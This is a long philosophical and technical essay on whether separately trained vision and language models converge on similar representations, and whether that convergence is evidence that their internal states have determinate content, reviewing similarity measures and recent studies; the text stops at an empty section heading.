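# Convergence of representations across AI models as evidence for determinate content

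## Representation, content and the question convergence is meant to answer

Representational convergence is the tendency of neural networks trained separately, often on quite different data, to arrange the same things in similar ways. In a simple case, researchers give pictures of a dog, a wolf and a truck to a network trained only on photographs, and the three words to a network trained only on text. Both networks place "dog" nearer to "wolf" than to "truck". The agreement is rough. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) gives a similar example and notes that two models may well differ over whether "dog" belongs closer to "cat" or to "wolf".

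One interpretation is that the internal states of both networks stand for dogs and wolves, much as a person's thoughts do, since the animals themselves seem to be the only thing the two networks share. A more cautious interpretation is that photographs and sentences contain similar patterns, and the networks have picked up those patterns. The disagreement is partly about measurements and partly about what makes any physical state stand for one thing rather than another, a much older problem in the philosophy of mind.

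"Nearer" has an exact meaning here. Each input sets off a pattern of activity in the network, and researchers write that pattern down as a vector, a list with one number for each artificial neuron. Vectors from two different networks do not allow direct comparison, because the networks may have different numbers of neurons and the order of the neurons is arbitrary. What researchers compare is the similarity structure, the pattern of which inputs each network treats as near or far from one another. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, the paper around which most of the present debate turns, define a representation as a function f that assigns a vector to every input. Its kernel is a table that gives a similarity for every pair of inputs:

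K(x, y) = ⟨f(x), f(y)⟩

The angle brackets denote the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. Suppose a tiny vision model gives dog the vector (2, 1), wolf (2, 0) and truck (0, 1), while a tiny language model with three neurons gives them (−1, 0, 2), (0, 0, 2) and (−1, 0, 0). The vectors are very different, but the kernel entries are the same in both models: 4 for dog and wolf, 1 for dog and truck, and 0 for wolf and truck. Representational alignment is the degree to which two similarity structures agree. To compare a vision model with a language model, researchers need paired inputs, such as pictures with their captions. Real models agree far less than these toy ones. Huh and colleagues report a top score of 0.16 out of a possible 1 between vision and language.

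### Two senses of "representation"

Machine-learning engineers call a vector a representation whether or not it stands for anything. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a survey by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, notes that this usage can be so permissive that any non-constant function of some data counts as a representation of the data. By that standard, a person's heart rate represents their level of excitement. This loose usage lets engineers study the mathematical properties of vectors without first settling whether the vectors are about anything. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026), which applies the philosophical literature to convergence, accepts the usage but objects to the step from alignment between vectors to a claim about what we can learn about reality from them.

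Philosophers and cognitive scientists usually use "representation" more narrowly, to mean an entity inside a system that stands for, or is about, something else, often something outside the system, as Martínez (2025) puts it in *Mental Representation*. What the entity stands for is its content, and the internal state that carries the content is the vehicle. The two are easy to confuse. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, observe that researchers who study the inner workings of networks use the word "feature" sometimes for a direction in the space of activations and sometimes for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. The direction is a vehicle, and the bridge is its content if the direction really does stand for it.

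The usual test for whether something has content is whether it can be in error. Smoke indicates fire, but it cannot be false, because smoke without fire does not indicate fire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates the contrast with measles. Colleen's spots mean measles only if she has measles, whereas the sentence "Colleen currently has measles" keeps its meaning even when she is well, and thoughts are like the sentence in this respect. In a case from Baker and colleagues, two people look at the same scene, one of them through prisms that flip the image. Their visual states depend on the scene to the same degree and so carry the same amount of information about it, yet the person with the prisms reaches left for an object on the right. It is natural to explain this mistake as misrepresentation, but information alone gives no basis for that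 explanation.

A state might have content even though nothing settles what that content is. Some cells in the primary visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a dark one at a certain angle. Such a cell might stand for an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects in the world, or a bit of texture. Baker and colleagues note that, on the purely informational conception, it plausibly stands for all of them at once. Content is determinate when there is a fact that the state stands for one candidate rather than its rivals. Williams and colleagues raise a similar question about language models, asking whether they represent real-world entities or only the distributional properties of words, meaning which words tend to occur together in text. For example, the vector for "dog" could be about dogs or about the word "dog".

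Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content* describes Noam Chomsky's view that talk of a state as a representation *of* something is informal motivation and not part of the scientific theory. On this view, a theory of vision sorts states by their role in processing and doesn't need them to be about anything. If Chomsky is right, convergence may show that two networks contain states of the same type, but there is nothing further to discover about content. Egan objects that the view counts too many states as representations, because intelligent systems have all sorts of intermediate states and surely not all of them represent something.

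### The disjunction problem

The simplest account of content is the causal one, on which a state stands for whatever causes it. Landau and Keren illustrate the problem with an observer in whom dogs regularly cause a certain state. A horse in poor light then causes the same state. We would normally say that the observer has mistaken the horse for a dog. But if causes fix content, the state stands for *dog or horse in poor light*, and the observer has made no mistake. Fodor (1984) gave this difficulty its best-known form in *Semantics, Wisconsin style*. Philosophers call it the disjunction problem because the unwanted content always contains an "or". In a 1989 chapter, *Covariance II*, the philosopher Robert Cummins points out that any reason a crude causal theorist has to allege a misrepresentation is, on the theorist's own view, a better reason to think that someone has misdescribed the content.

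The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several reasons why it is not enough to count only causes that operate under normal conditions, in good light and at a sensible distance. Even in good light, a dog affects an observer through a pattern on the retina, so the state might represent the pattern rather than the dog. And if only dogs in good light cause the state under normal conditions, its content might be *dog in good light*, which would not apply to dogs at dusk.

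The distality problem is the question of which link in the causal chain a representation is about. It is worse for networks than for animals. In a vision model, the chain runs from the dog through reflected light and a camera to an array of pixels, and then to a vector inside the model. In a language model, it runs from dogs to people, to the text they write, and then to the vector. Every link correlates with the vector, and the nearest links generally correlate best.

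In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober examined whether a cleverer use of the correlations could pick out the right link and exclude the horse. They considered eight rules that assign content from causal relations and probabilities alone, along with 240 hybrids of those rules. One of the eight, for instance, makes X the content of a state if the probability of X, given the state, is 1. Another picks whichever X the state confirms most strongly. Some of the rules could handle the disjunction problem and some could handle the distality problem, but none could handle both. This does not prove that every possible rule of this kind fails, and Roche and Sober see some promise in one line of response.

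Still, the result matters for convergence, because a kernel records how a system's states vary with its inputs. Suppose two vision models both place the dimly lit horse among the dogs. Their kernels match, which raises the alignment score by the same amount whether the shared state means *dog* and both models are wrong, or it means *dog or dim horse* and both are right. Landau and Keren conclude in general terms that measures of this kind cannot resolve the disjunction problem, and this seems right.

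### Three families of answer

Causal and informational theories hold that a state's content comes from what it reliably indicates, and try to say which indications count. In Fred Dretske's 1981 version, as Cummins summarises it, a state carries the information that p if the probability of p, given the state, is 1. Its content is the piece of information that no other piece contains. The information that something is a dog, for example, contains the information that it is an animal, so the content is "dog" rather than "animal". If a horse triggered the "dog" state even once, the probability would fall below 1, so Dretske applies the requirement only during a training period, after which errors become possible. This probably doesn't help with neural networks, which make errors throughout training. Fodor's later proposal is that horses trigger the "dog" state only because dogs do, whereas dogs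 would still trigger it if horses stopped. Cummins doubts that the dependence runs only one way. In his example, shrews trigger a person's "mouse" state because they look like mice. If shrews stopped triggering it because that look no longer had any effect, mice would stop triggering it too.

Theories of structural correspondence locate content in a pattern of relations. The dots on a map do not look like towns, but the distances between the dots mirror the distances between the towns, which is why the map can guide a traveller and why it can be wrong. Facchin notes that philosophers of cognitive science find such accounts increasingly attractive, and names Churchland and Shea among their sources. Kernels seem to suit these theories, since a kernel is just a pattern of relations. An old objection is that a photograph of Judy resembles her identical twin Trudy just as well, so resemblance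 cannot be what makes it a picture of Judy. The problem is worse for abstract relations because "mappings are cheap", as Egan puts it, and a set of states will correspond to a great many domains if there is enough freedom in pairing things up. Defenders therefore generally ask for an exploited correspondence, one that the system's processing depends on and that explains its success at some task.

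The remaining family appeals to function or use. Teleosemantics, its best-known member, treats a representation like any other biological trait. A heart that fails to pump is still a heart because hearts evolved to pump. Similarly, a state whose function is to indicate dogs is in error when a horse triggers it. Baker and colleagues apply the idea to the brain area that responds to faces and, in some people, to electric outlets that look like faces. Judged only by the information it carries, the area represents *face or outlet*. Once the description includes the task of identifying other people, the response to the outlet is a mistake.

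Function need not come from evolution. Evolutionary versions of the theory face a standard difficulty in Donald Davidson's Swampman, an imaginary duplicate of a human being that lightning produces by accident in a swamp. Swampman has no evolutionary history and so, on those versions, no thoughts. Landau and Keren draw on Nicholas Shea, who also allows functions to arise from learning and feedback, so a trained network could acquire them. But it is not clear that functions are specific enough. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a book that applies philosophical theories of meaning to AI systems, reports Fodor's objection that functions leave content indeterminate. The stock example is a frog that snaps its tongue at flies. Natural selection favoured the state that causes the snap, but in the frog's surroundings the flies were also food and small dark moving things, so the history of selection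 does not obviously settle which of these the state represents. Something similar seems to hold for a language model. Training preserved its "dog" state because the state helped to predict text, and it is an open question whether that gives the state the function of tracking dogs or only of tracking words.

No theory in any of these families is generally accepted. This makes convergence harder to use as evidence, because the same finding can be highly relevant to content according to one theory and barely relevant according to another.

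### Two readings of the agreement

The platonic representation hypothesis is Huh and colleagues' claim that networks are converging on a "shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. Images and text are the shadows, and the networks are supposed to be recovering the world that casts them. Phillip Isola, the paper's senior author, told Quanta Magazine that vision and language models agree because they are "both shadows of the same world". *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review that extends the hypothesis to brain recordings, similarly takes agreement across kinds of data to suggest that models approximate the world's underlying structure.

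These statements come close to what may be called the world reading, the view that convergence is evidence that network states stand for particular properties of the world. They fall short of it because a model could approximate the world's overall structure without there being any fact about what a given state in the model stands for. The disjunction problem is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

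On the statistics reading, convergence shows only that models have captured regularities common to their data. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models of widely varying sizes, bluntly states a version of this view, describing the convergence left after training as "the residue of shared architecture and shared data statistics" and not as evidence of a common model of reality. Landau and Keren hold, more cautiously, that the evidence is compatible with the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. They also cite *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, in which Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that much of the apparent agreement disappears after a statistical correction.

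The two readings are less opposed than they sound, because the world causes the statistics. Dogs and wolves both have fur and four legs and descend from common ancestors, so photographs of them share shapes and textures, and people use many of the same words about them. As *Machines of Meaning* (2024) observes, patterns of word use reflect how we talk about the world. A network that captures the regularities in such data has captured something partly caused by dogs and wolves. The regularities also reflect a good deal about people, because photographers choose their subjects and writers mention what seems worth mentioning.

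The phrase "shared statistical model of reality" is ambiguous between the two readings. "Of reality" suggests the world reading, but a defender of the statistics reading could accept "statistical model". Huh and colleagues leave the choice open. In their mathematical treatment, the world is a sequence of events that give rise to observations. An event may be a state of the world, but it may also be any variable that indexes observations, "with no further physical meaning". In a footnote they suggest that the joint distribution of these indices, which gives the probability of each combination, might itself be the platonic reality. If so, modelling the statistics is the same as modelling reality. Yet they also compare their hypothesis with convergent realism, the view that successful scientific theories are closing in on the truth, and Landau and Keren argue that this comparison is hard to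 take seriously without the stronger interpretation.

Both readings are compatible with the claim that networks model regularities the world produced. On the world reading, at least some of the resulting states also represent particular properties and can therefore misrepresent them. On the statistics reading, convergence gives no reason to think so. Testing the difference requires comparing two incompatible claims: that some of the shared states have such content, and that the networks share only regularities.

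### How to weigh a finding

A finding favours one claim over a rival only so far as the finding is more probable if the claim is true than if the rival is. In symbols, with W for the world claim, S for the statistics claim and E for the finding:

P(W | E) / P(S | E) = [P(E | W) / P(E | S)] × [P(W) / P(S)]

The left-hand side is the odds between the two claims after the finding, and the last factor is the odds before it. The bracketed ratio between them is the factor by which the finding changes the odds. If that ratio is 1, the odds stay the same, even if the finding is remarkable in other respects.

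This is easy to miss because a remarkable finding usually refutes something. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that someone assigns a probability of 40% to the world claim, 40% to the statistics claim, and 20% to the possibility that networks agree only by accident. An experiment then finds strong agreement between a vision model and a language model. The probability of this result is 90% under either the world claim or the statistics claim, but 1% if networks agree only by accident.

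| Claim | Before | Probability of the finding | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some shared states stand for particular properties | 40% | 0.9 | 49.9% |
| Shared regularities and nothing more | 40% | 0.9 | 49.9% |
| Accident | 20% | 0.01 | 0.3% |

The finding nearly rules out accident. It raises confidence in the world claim and in its rival by ten points each, so the odds between them are still even.

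A weaker finding can be better evidence. Suppose researchers observe a modest agreement that has a probability of 0.6 on the world claim and 0.2 on the statistics claim. If the two claims start at even odds and we set accident aside, the probability of the world claim rises to 75%. The finding supports the world claim because it is much less probable on the statistics claim, so the source of the models' data is important. Quanta Magazine explains that when several models learn from the same dataset, the stronger ones may grow alike because they learn its quirks better. Agreement between models trained on different datasets is better evidence of shared features of the world, and agreement between models trained on different kinds of data is better still, because a quirk of one dataset is less likely to explain it.

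Convergence is no harder to explain by regularities that the datasets share. Alexei Efros, a computer-vision researcher at Berkeley who advised three of the four researchers behind "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis", objects that the Wikipedia pictures and captions used in the paper's test were designed to carry very similar information. He thinks most of what we encounter is hard to translate between images and words. If Efros is right, agreement on those pairs is close to what we would expect under the statistics claim. If the probability of agreement under that claim rises from 0.2 to 0.5, while its probability under the world claim stays at 0.6, the probability of the world claim drops from 75% to about 55%.

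The 0.6 is also open to dispute, since it depends on what makes a state represent something. If reliable indication is enough, states with content are likely to show up as matching kernels. If content also depends on how the network uses the state, two networks could have matching kernels but use the underlying states for different purposes, or for none, and comparing kernels would provide little evidence about content.

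## Measured similarity between vision models and language models

A network trained only on photographs and a network trained only on text cannot process the same input. To claim that they represent things similarly, researchers have to decide which inputs count as equivalent and what counts as similarity. Since 2024, several groups have changed one or the other of these choices and drawn quite different conclusions from largely the same models.

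### From captioned pictures to a score

Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They ran the pictures through a vision model and the captions through a language model, and recorded the activations at every layer. A caption produces one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), so they averaged these into a single vector. They also trimmed extreme activation values, which later work found to be important. Each model then had 1,024 vectors, from which they computed a 1,024-by-1,024 kernel.

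The two kernels come from different models but have the same layout. Row 17 of the vision kernel holds the similarities between picture 17 and every other picture, and row 17 of the language kernel does the same for caption 17 and the other captions. People paired the pictures with the captions, and this pairing is the only link between the two kernels.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score compares the tables one row at a time. For item i, let A(i) be the k items most similar to it in the vision model, and B(i) the k items most similar to it in the language model. With n items in all, the score is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

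score = (1/n) × Σᵢ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

Huh and colleagues set k at 10. Suppose one item is a lighthouse. If two of the ten items with the nearest pictures are also among the ten with the nearest captions, the lighthouse scores 0.2. The score for the two models is the average over all 1,024 items. If the models had nothing in common, each item in one set of ten would have a 10 in 1,023 chance of being in the other, so the expected score would be about 0.0098. The top score of 0.16 is about sixteen times that, but it means that an average of only 1.6 of the ten neighbours were shared and more than eight were different.

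The neighbour score uses only the two sets of ten neighbours, whereas representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, uses every pair of items. Researchers list the distance between the items in each pair for each model, which gives 523,776 distances for 1,024 items, and then correlate the two lists. The version most relevant here correlates the ranks of the distances, so a score of 1 means that both models put all the pairs in the same order from closest to farthest.

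Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also uses the whole table. Researchers first centre each kernel by subtracting average similarities, so that the entries show how alike two items are relative to the rest. They then treat the two centred tables, K̄ and L̄, as two long lists of numbers and measure how nearly the lists point in the same direction:

CKA = Σ K̄ᵢⱼL̄ᵢⱼ / √(Σ K̄ᵢⱼ² × Σ L̄ᵢⱼ²)

Large entries contribute the most to these sums, and they come mainly from the few directions along which a model's vectors vary most. If both models strongly separate portraits from landscapes, CKA can be high even when the two arrange the portraits quite differently.

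The three measures can also disagree in the other direction. If a second model stretches long distances more than short ones but keeps them all in order, every item has the same neighbours as before and the ranks are unchanged. The neighbour score and RSA are therefore both perfect, but CKA can fall.

### The rise with capability

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with one another, using 1,000 photographs of scenes, and tested each model on 19 image-classification tasks. Models that solved more of the tasks had more similar representations. But 60 of the 78 were networks of two standard designs, trained on a wide assortment of natural and synthetic image collections. A network trained on synthetic patterns is likely to be both weak and unusual, so this comparison does not cleanly separate the effect of competence from that of similar training data.

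They then compared language models from three families with vision models trained in several ways. The better a language model was at predicting ordinary web text, the more closely it aligned with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models also aligned more closely with language models. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures with their captions, aligned more closely with language models than vision models trained on pictures alone did, as one would expect.

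This rise matters more to the platonic representation hypothesis than any single score. If the overlap between vision and language models keeps growing as they improve, that suggests they are converging on a shared representation. A fixed amount of overlap would show only that they have something in common.

Huh and colleagues left open whether a score of 0.16 indicates strong alignment with some noise, or poor alignment with major differences still to explain. They had first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend. They preferred to compare nearest neighbours because the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not be important. That reason is sensible, but they settled on this measure after getting a less favourable result from another.

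### Chance agreement in wide and deep models

Better language models also tend to be larger, and size can raise a similarity score even when two models have nothing in common. Gröger and colleagues identified two ways this happens.

One problem concerns width, the number of entries in a model's vectors. In a very wide model, the vectors of unrelated items tend to be nearly at right angles, so the kernel has large entries where an item is compared with itself and small entries everywhere else. Any two such kernels look alike. Gröger and colleagues showed that the CKA expected by chance grows roughly with the ratio of dimensions to items, and some of the models in the original comparison had eight times as many dimensions as items. The neighbour score's chance level depends only on k and n, so it mostly avoids this problem.

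Greater depth can also raise the similarity score by chance. Researchers rarely know in advance which layers of two models correspond, so Huh and colleagues, like many others, compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons, while two 48-layer models give 2,304, and the highest of 2,304 chance scores will usually exceed the highest of 144.

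The correction uses shuffling. Gröger and colleagues gave each picture the wrong caption at random, repeated the entire analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers, and did this many times. They took as a threshold, τ, the score that only about 5% of the shuffled results exceeded. They then rescaled the real score s so that the threshold became 0 and perfect agreement remained 1:

calibrated score = max[(s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0]

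With a threshold of 0.02, for instance, a score of 0.16 would become 0.14. A CKA score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 would shrink to 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 items. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between the neighbour score and capability stayed near 0.85. They also looked for agreement on how far away the neighbours are, and found none after calibration. They therefore proposed a weaker, "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which items are near each other but not on the overall shape of the space.

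The loss of the CKA trend may partly be a product of the correction. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the threshold for a best-layer score follows whichever layers have the highest chance level, and these need not be the layers that produced the best real score. If the chance level grows faster than the score along a family of models, calibration can erase a trend or even reverse it. They measured the rank correlation between CKA and language-model size in four families:

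| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

With the layer fixed in advance, at the middle or the end of each network, the calibrated trend kept its original sign in all four families. Two of the families have only three model sizes, so these results are not strong evidence that CKA rises with scale. But they do make the contrast between measures of neighbours and measures of overall shape less certain than it first appeared.

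Shi and colleagues also found that the trends in the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models depended on whether extreme values were trimmed. The trends for CKA and for neighbours were 0.70 and 0.84 with the trimming that Huh and colleagues had used, but −1.00 and −0.92 without it. Trimming may be justified, since language models often have a few enormous activations that dominate the rest. But a trend that changes sign with a preprocessing step is a weak basis for predictions about future models.

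Shuffling the captions tests only whether the agreement is due to chance. The world claim and the statistics claim both predict that it is not, so this calibration gives little reason to favor one over the other.

### A larger pool of neighbours

In a pool of 1,024 items, a picture's ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1%, but they may not be very near. If the pool contains only four lighthouses, the rest of the list for a lighthouse will consist of towers, harbours and whatever else is closest. Two models' lists may share these items simply because the pool contains no better matches.

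In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this by enlarging the pool. Alexei Efros, who had objected to the Wikipedia captions, is a co-author. The team kept the original 1,024 items as queries but drew the neighbours from a million Wikipedia pairs, and then from 15 million pairs collected from the web. Their main comparison was between DINOv2, a vision model trained on pictures without labels or captions, and OpenLLaMA, an open language model. From the smallest pool to the largest, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with ten neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with one.

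Some fall in agreement might be inevitable, because the task gets harder as the pool grows. To test this, Koepke and colleagues compared models of the same kind. Two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes chose the same nearest caption about 60% of the time, whether the pool held a thousand items or a million. Two DINOv2 models agreed on the nearest picture 35% to 45% of the time. Models from the same family may be too easy a comparison, but agreement between DINOv2 and CLIP, which were trained differently, also held up far better than agreement between vision and language models. Over the range of pool sizes where agreement between vision and language models fell by a factor of 50, agreement between models of the same kind at most halved.

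One of the paper's examples shows how this can happen. For a picture of a car, the vision model's nearest neighbour is another car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car. Both are reasonable neighbours. If a small pool had contained only one other car, that car might have been the nearest neighbour in both models.

When Koepke and colleagues let the neighbourhood grow with the pool, so that it always contained the nearest 1%, the score stayed stable. Shi and colleagues present this as a partial correction to the finding, since a fixed number of neighbours covers shorter distances in a larger pool. Koepke and colleagues interpret the fall in the score in much the same way, and conclude from it that the shared structure is coarse. This also affects the Aristotelian hypothesis, because the "local" neighbourhoods that survived calibration each covered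 1% of a small and varied collection. Koepke and colleagues therefore regard them as another view of the same coarse overlap.

A rough calculation shows how coarse the agreement might be. Suppose two models sort 1,024 items into the same sixteen categories of 64, but arrange the items within each category in unrelated ways. Each item's ten nearest neighbours will come from the 63 others in its category, so the expected score is 10/63, or about 0.16. Two models could therefore match the best score in the original study by agreeing only on sixteen broad categories.

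Real models probably share somewhat more than a fixed set of categories. If they agreed only on those categories, a pool 64 times as large would cut the score by a factor of about 64. Shi and colleagues enlarged a pool of captioned photographs from 256 to 16,384, and the median score for vision and language fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, a factor of only about 11, so some agreement persists at finer scales. It is harder to say how much of this agreement is interesting, because Koepke and colleagues found that the matches remaining in their largest pools were mostly near-duplicates that their filter had missed.

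The trend with capability also depends on how many neighbours are compared. In the pool of a million, stronger language models were no better aligned with vision on the ten nearest neighbours, but they were better aligned on the nearest 1%. Koepke and colleagues also added recent language models to the original small test, bringing the total to 55 models. When capability was measured by benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models did not follow the older models' trend, and their alignment with DINOv2 levelled off. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to plain language prediction.

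### Where the agreement stops

Short captions may partly explain the low agreement between vision models and language models. A caption that reads "Lighthouse in Brittany" leaves out nearly everything in the picture, and no language model could recover the missing detail. Koepke and colleagues therefore had Google's Gemini write descriptions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into labelled classes. Richer captions raised the agreement, but it stopped rising somewhere between 100 and 250 words.

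The remaining similarity depended heavily on the measure. Agreement between vision and language models was 83–92% of the agreement between two good vision models on the same pictures when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% when measured by RSA. This fits how the measures work, since CKA mostly reflects the largest divisions among the items, while RSA counts every pair.

To locate the agreement more precisely, Koepke and colleagues kept only the three directions along which each model's vectors vary most. The RSA score between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA was then 0.75, and restoring all the other directions lowered it to 0.55. The extra directions do not seem to be noise, because restoring them had almost no effect on the agreement between two vision models or between two language models. Models of the same kind share this finer structure, but vision models and language models do not share it with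 each other. Koepke and colleagues describe the two kinds of model as having different *Umwelten*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the perceptual worlds that different animals inhabit.

One of their results fits this account less well. When they measured RSA separately inside each ImageNet class, so that dogs of one breed were compared only with each other, the similarity between vision and language models reached 77–85% of the vision benchmark. That is a larger share than for the ordering of all pairs, and similar to the share for the arrangement of whole classes (0.79, against 0.94 for the weakest pair of vision models). The models apparently share some order within a category. But the captions may explain a good part of this. Gemini wrote them from the photographs, so a 500-word description includes many of the visual details that would make two pictures of a spaniel look alike.

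Attempts to match pictures with captions without any paired examples suggest a similarly coarse resemblance. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) rotated a vision model's vectors onto a language model's using only the shapes of the two clouds of points. Phillip Isola, the senior author of the original hypothesis, is a coauthor. For the average picture, 15.4% of the captions ended up closer than the correct one, compared with 50% for random matching and 0.06% for CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned pictures. In a collection of 5,000 captions, that would put about 770 ahead of the correct one on average, compared with three for CLIP. Schnaus and colleagues describe the structure they recovered as coarse, and their method begins by matching whole clusters because individual points provide too little information.

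### Clearer captions and better baselines

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, re-examined the claim that the trend had stopped. They measured the alignment of 21 language models with DINOv3, a newer version of DINOv2, and compared it with performance on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The correlation was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.26 (not statistically significant) with short machine-written captions. It was 0.66 with DOCCI, a set of photographs with long, careful descriptions written by people, and stayed there after calibration.

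Caption length does not seem to explain this. Herbst and colleagues had a language model cut the DOCCI captions to about a tenth of their length while keeping the most important content, and the correlation was still 0.59. They suggest that the correlation depends on whether captions are clean and visually informative.

Koepke and colleagues and Herbst and colleagues could both be right, because they tested different things. Koepke and colleagues examined whether newer models continue the trend seen in older ones, while Herbst and colleagues examined whether alignment and ability are correlated across a mixed set of models. Herbst and colleagues also didn't measure fine agreement, since they used ten neighbours in a pool of 1,024. The correlation they found depends on the ability tested. It was 0.73 for a test of school science but not significant for grade-school mathematics, which may draw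 less on knowledge of what things look like.

The effect of better captions does not clearly favor either the world claim or the statistics claim. If models are recovering the world behind the data, a clearer description should reveal more of what the models share. But a faithful description also makes the image and the text more alike, which was Efros's worry about the Wikipedia pairs, so the statistics claim also predicts the stronger trend fairly well.

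Herbst and colleagues also provided some of the comparisons needed to interpret a score. On DOCCI and another set of photographs with human-written captions, the best pairs of separately trained vision and language models scored just above 0.3, while pairs of models working on the same kind of data scored around 0.5. Using a different measure, *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) likewise reports that the similarities in vision and text models differ about three times as much as those in two models of the same kind.

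The separately trained pairs scored higher than CLIP's own picture and text encoders, which OpenAI had trained to work together. Yet CLIP is far better at finding the right caption for a picture, as the matching results show, so the neighbour score evidently measures something else. Each of CLIP's encoders can put a picture and its caption close together while arranging the surrounding items somewhat differently. The neighbour score therefore does not measure how well one model's states translate into another's, and a low score does not rule out good translation.

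Herbst and colleagues found the agreement between vision and language models mainly in later layers, and about 100 dimensions captured most of it, out of the 1,536 to 5,120 in the language models. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026), which uses another measure, reports that nearly every layer of a language model aligns with the deep layers of a vision model but not with the shallow ones. Shallow layers of vision models mostly register edges and textures, so this counts against the idea that the models share only low-level visual patterns. The result is consistent with an overlap in the kinds of thing that pictures and captions are about, and both readings allow such an overlap.

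### Neighbours without distances

By the autumn of 2026, researchers had used so many measures that some of their disagreement was plainly about terminology. In one paper, "local" agreement meant shared neighbours and "global" agreement meant CKA. CKA differs from shared neighbours both in covering the whole collection and in depending on how far apart items are, not just on which are close.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested global similarity with a measure that ignores distances. It compared the links in a vision model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the items into one network, with those in a language model's. Like agreement on neighbours, agreement on these links remained after calibration and generally rose with capability. The paper concluded that models converge on both local and global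 relations.

They then gave each shared link or neighbour less credit the more its length differed between the two models. At a moderate setting, which removes about 60% of the credit for a 10% difference in length, scores fell to 35–39% of their original value. At a setting ten times stricter, they fell to about 6%. You and colleagues acknowledge that the rule lowers scores by design. However, scores also rose less steeply with model capability as the rule became stricter, which is more informative than the overall drop.

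Shi and colleagues doubt that the spanning tree adds much. The tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and in their measurements these links made up about 88% of the links the two models shared. Most of the "global" agreement therefore repeats the neighbour score with k set at 1. The remaining links agreed more often than chance, but showed no established trend.

They propose ranking the measures by what perfect agreement on each would imply. If two models agree on every distance, they must also agree on the order of all distances, and if they agree on the order, they must agree on every item's neighbours and on the spanning tree. None of these implications holds in reverse. The idealised models in the original paper's mathematical argument agree on all distances, at the top of the ranking, whereas the published evidence consists of partial overlap between sets of neighbours,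 near the bottom. The ranking makes much of the dispute easier to follow, but it doesn't establish how much the models share.

Shi and colleagues tested whether vision and language models arrange items in the same way but on different scales, for example with the long distances stretched in one model. They compared 136 pairs of models. After a simple linear rescaling, allowing a nonlinear one explained at most about another 0.1% of the difference, so the models do put many pairs of items in a different order.

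### What contents this grain of agreement could support

If matching similarity structures are evidence of matching content, which is a generous assumption, the measurements support contents about as broad as *animal*, *vehicle* or *building*. Vision and language models separately arrive at groupings this broad, and do so well above chance. This is a substantive finding, because the formats of pixels and tokens don't guarantee that both kinds of model will group animals together.

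Even *animal* has alternatives, such as *living thing* or *thing with a face*, that may apply to nearly the same items in a set of a thousand assorted pictures and captions, so a kernel that fits one would fit the others almost as well. The evidence is weaker for narrower contents. The difference between *dog* and *dog or dim horse* depends on where a few unusual horses lie relative to a few dogs, and the difference between *dog* and *wolf* depends on relations within a small region of the space. A score of 0.16 is compatible with the two models arranging such regions in unrelated ways, and the results from larger pools suggest that they do so to a considerable extent.

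The models may still have narrower contents. A birdwatcher and a painter can agree about which birds are robins but disagree about which other bird is most like a robin, because one cares about song and the other about colour. Similarly, a vision model that groups cars by pose may still have states that track the make. A kernel combines every respect of similarity into a single number, so two models that register the same properties but weight them differently will have different neighbours. Weak fine-grained agreement therefore removes one reason to think the models share narrow contents, but it is only slight evidence that they don't.

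Models of the same kind often show fine-grained agreement. Two vision models often pick the same nearest picture out of a million, which is roughly what one would expect if they have states for particular breeds of dog. But two vision models have usually learned from similar photographs, so the statistics claim predicts the same behaviour. Agreement between vision and language models would be better evidence, but it is mostly coarse.

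## Mathematical explanations of why representations converge

What explains the coarse agreement between vision and language models affects how much that agreement counts as evidence. If it could be derived from regularities that photographs and text share, a defender of the statistics claim would expect it, and finding it would do little to support the world reading. It would support the world reading more strongly if the derivation also needed the premise that some states stand for particular things. The main derivations contain no such premise, although some come closer to one than others.

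### Many tasks, capacity and simplicity

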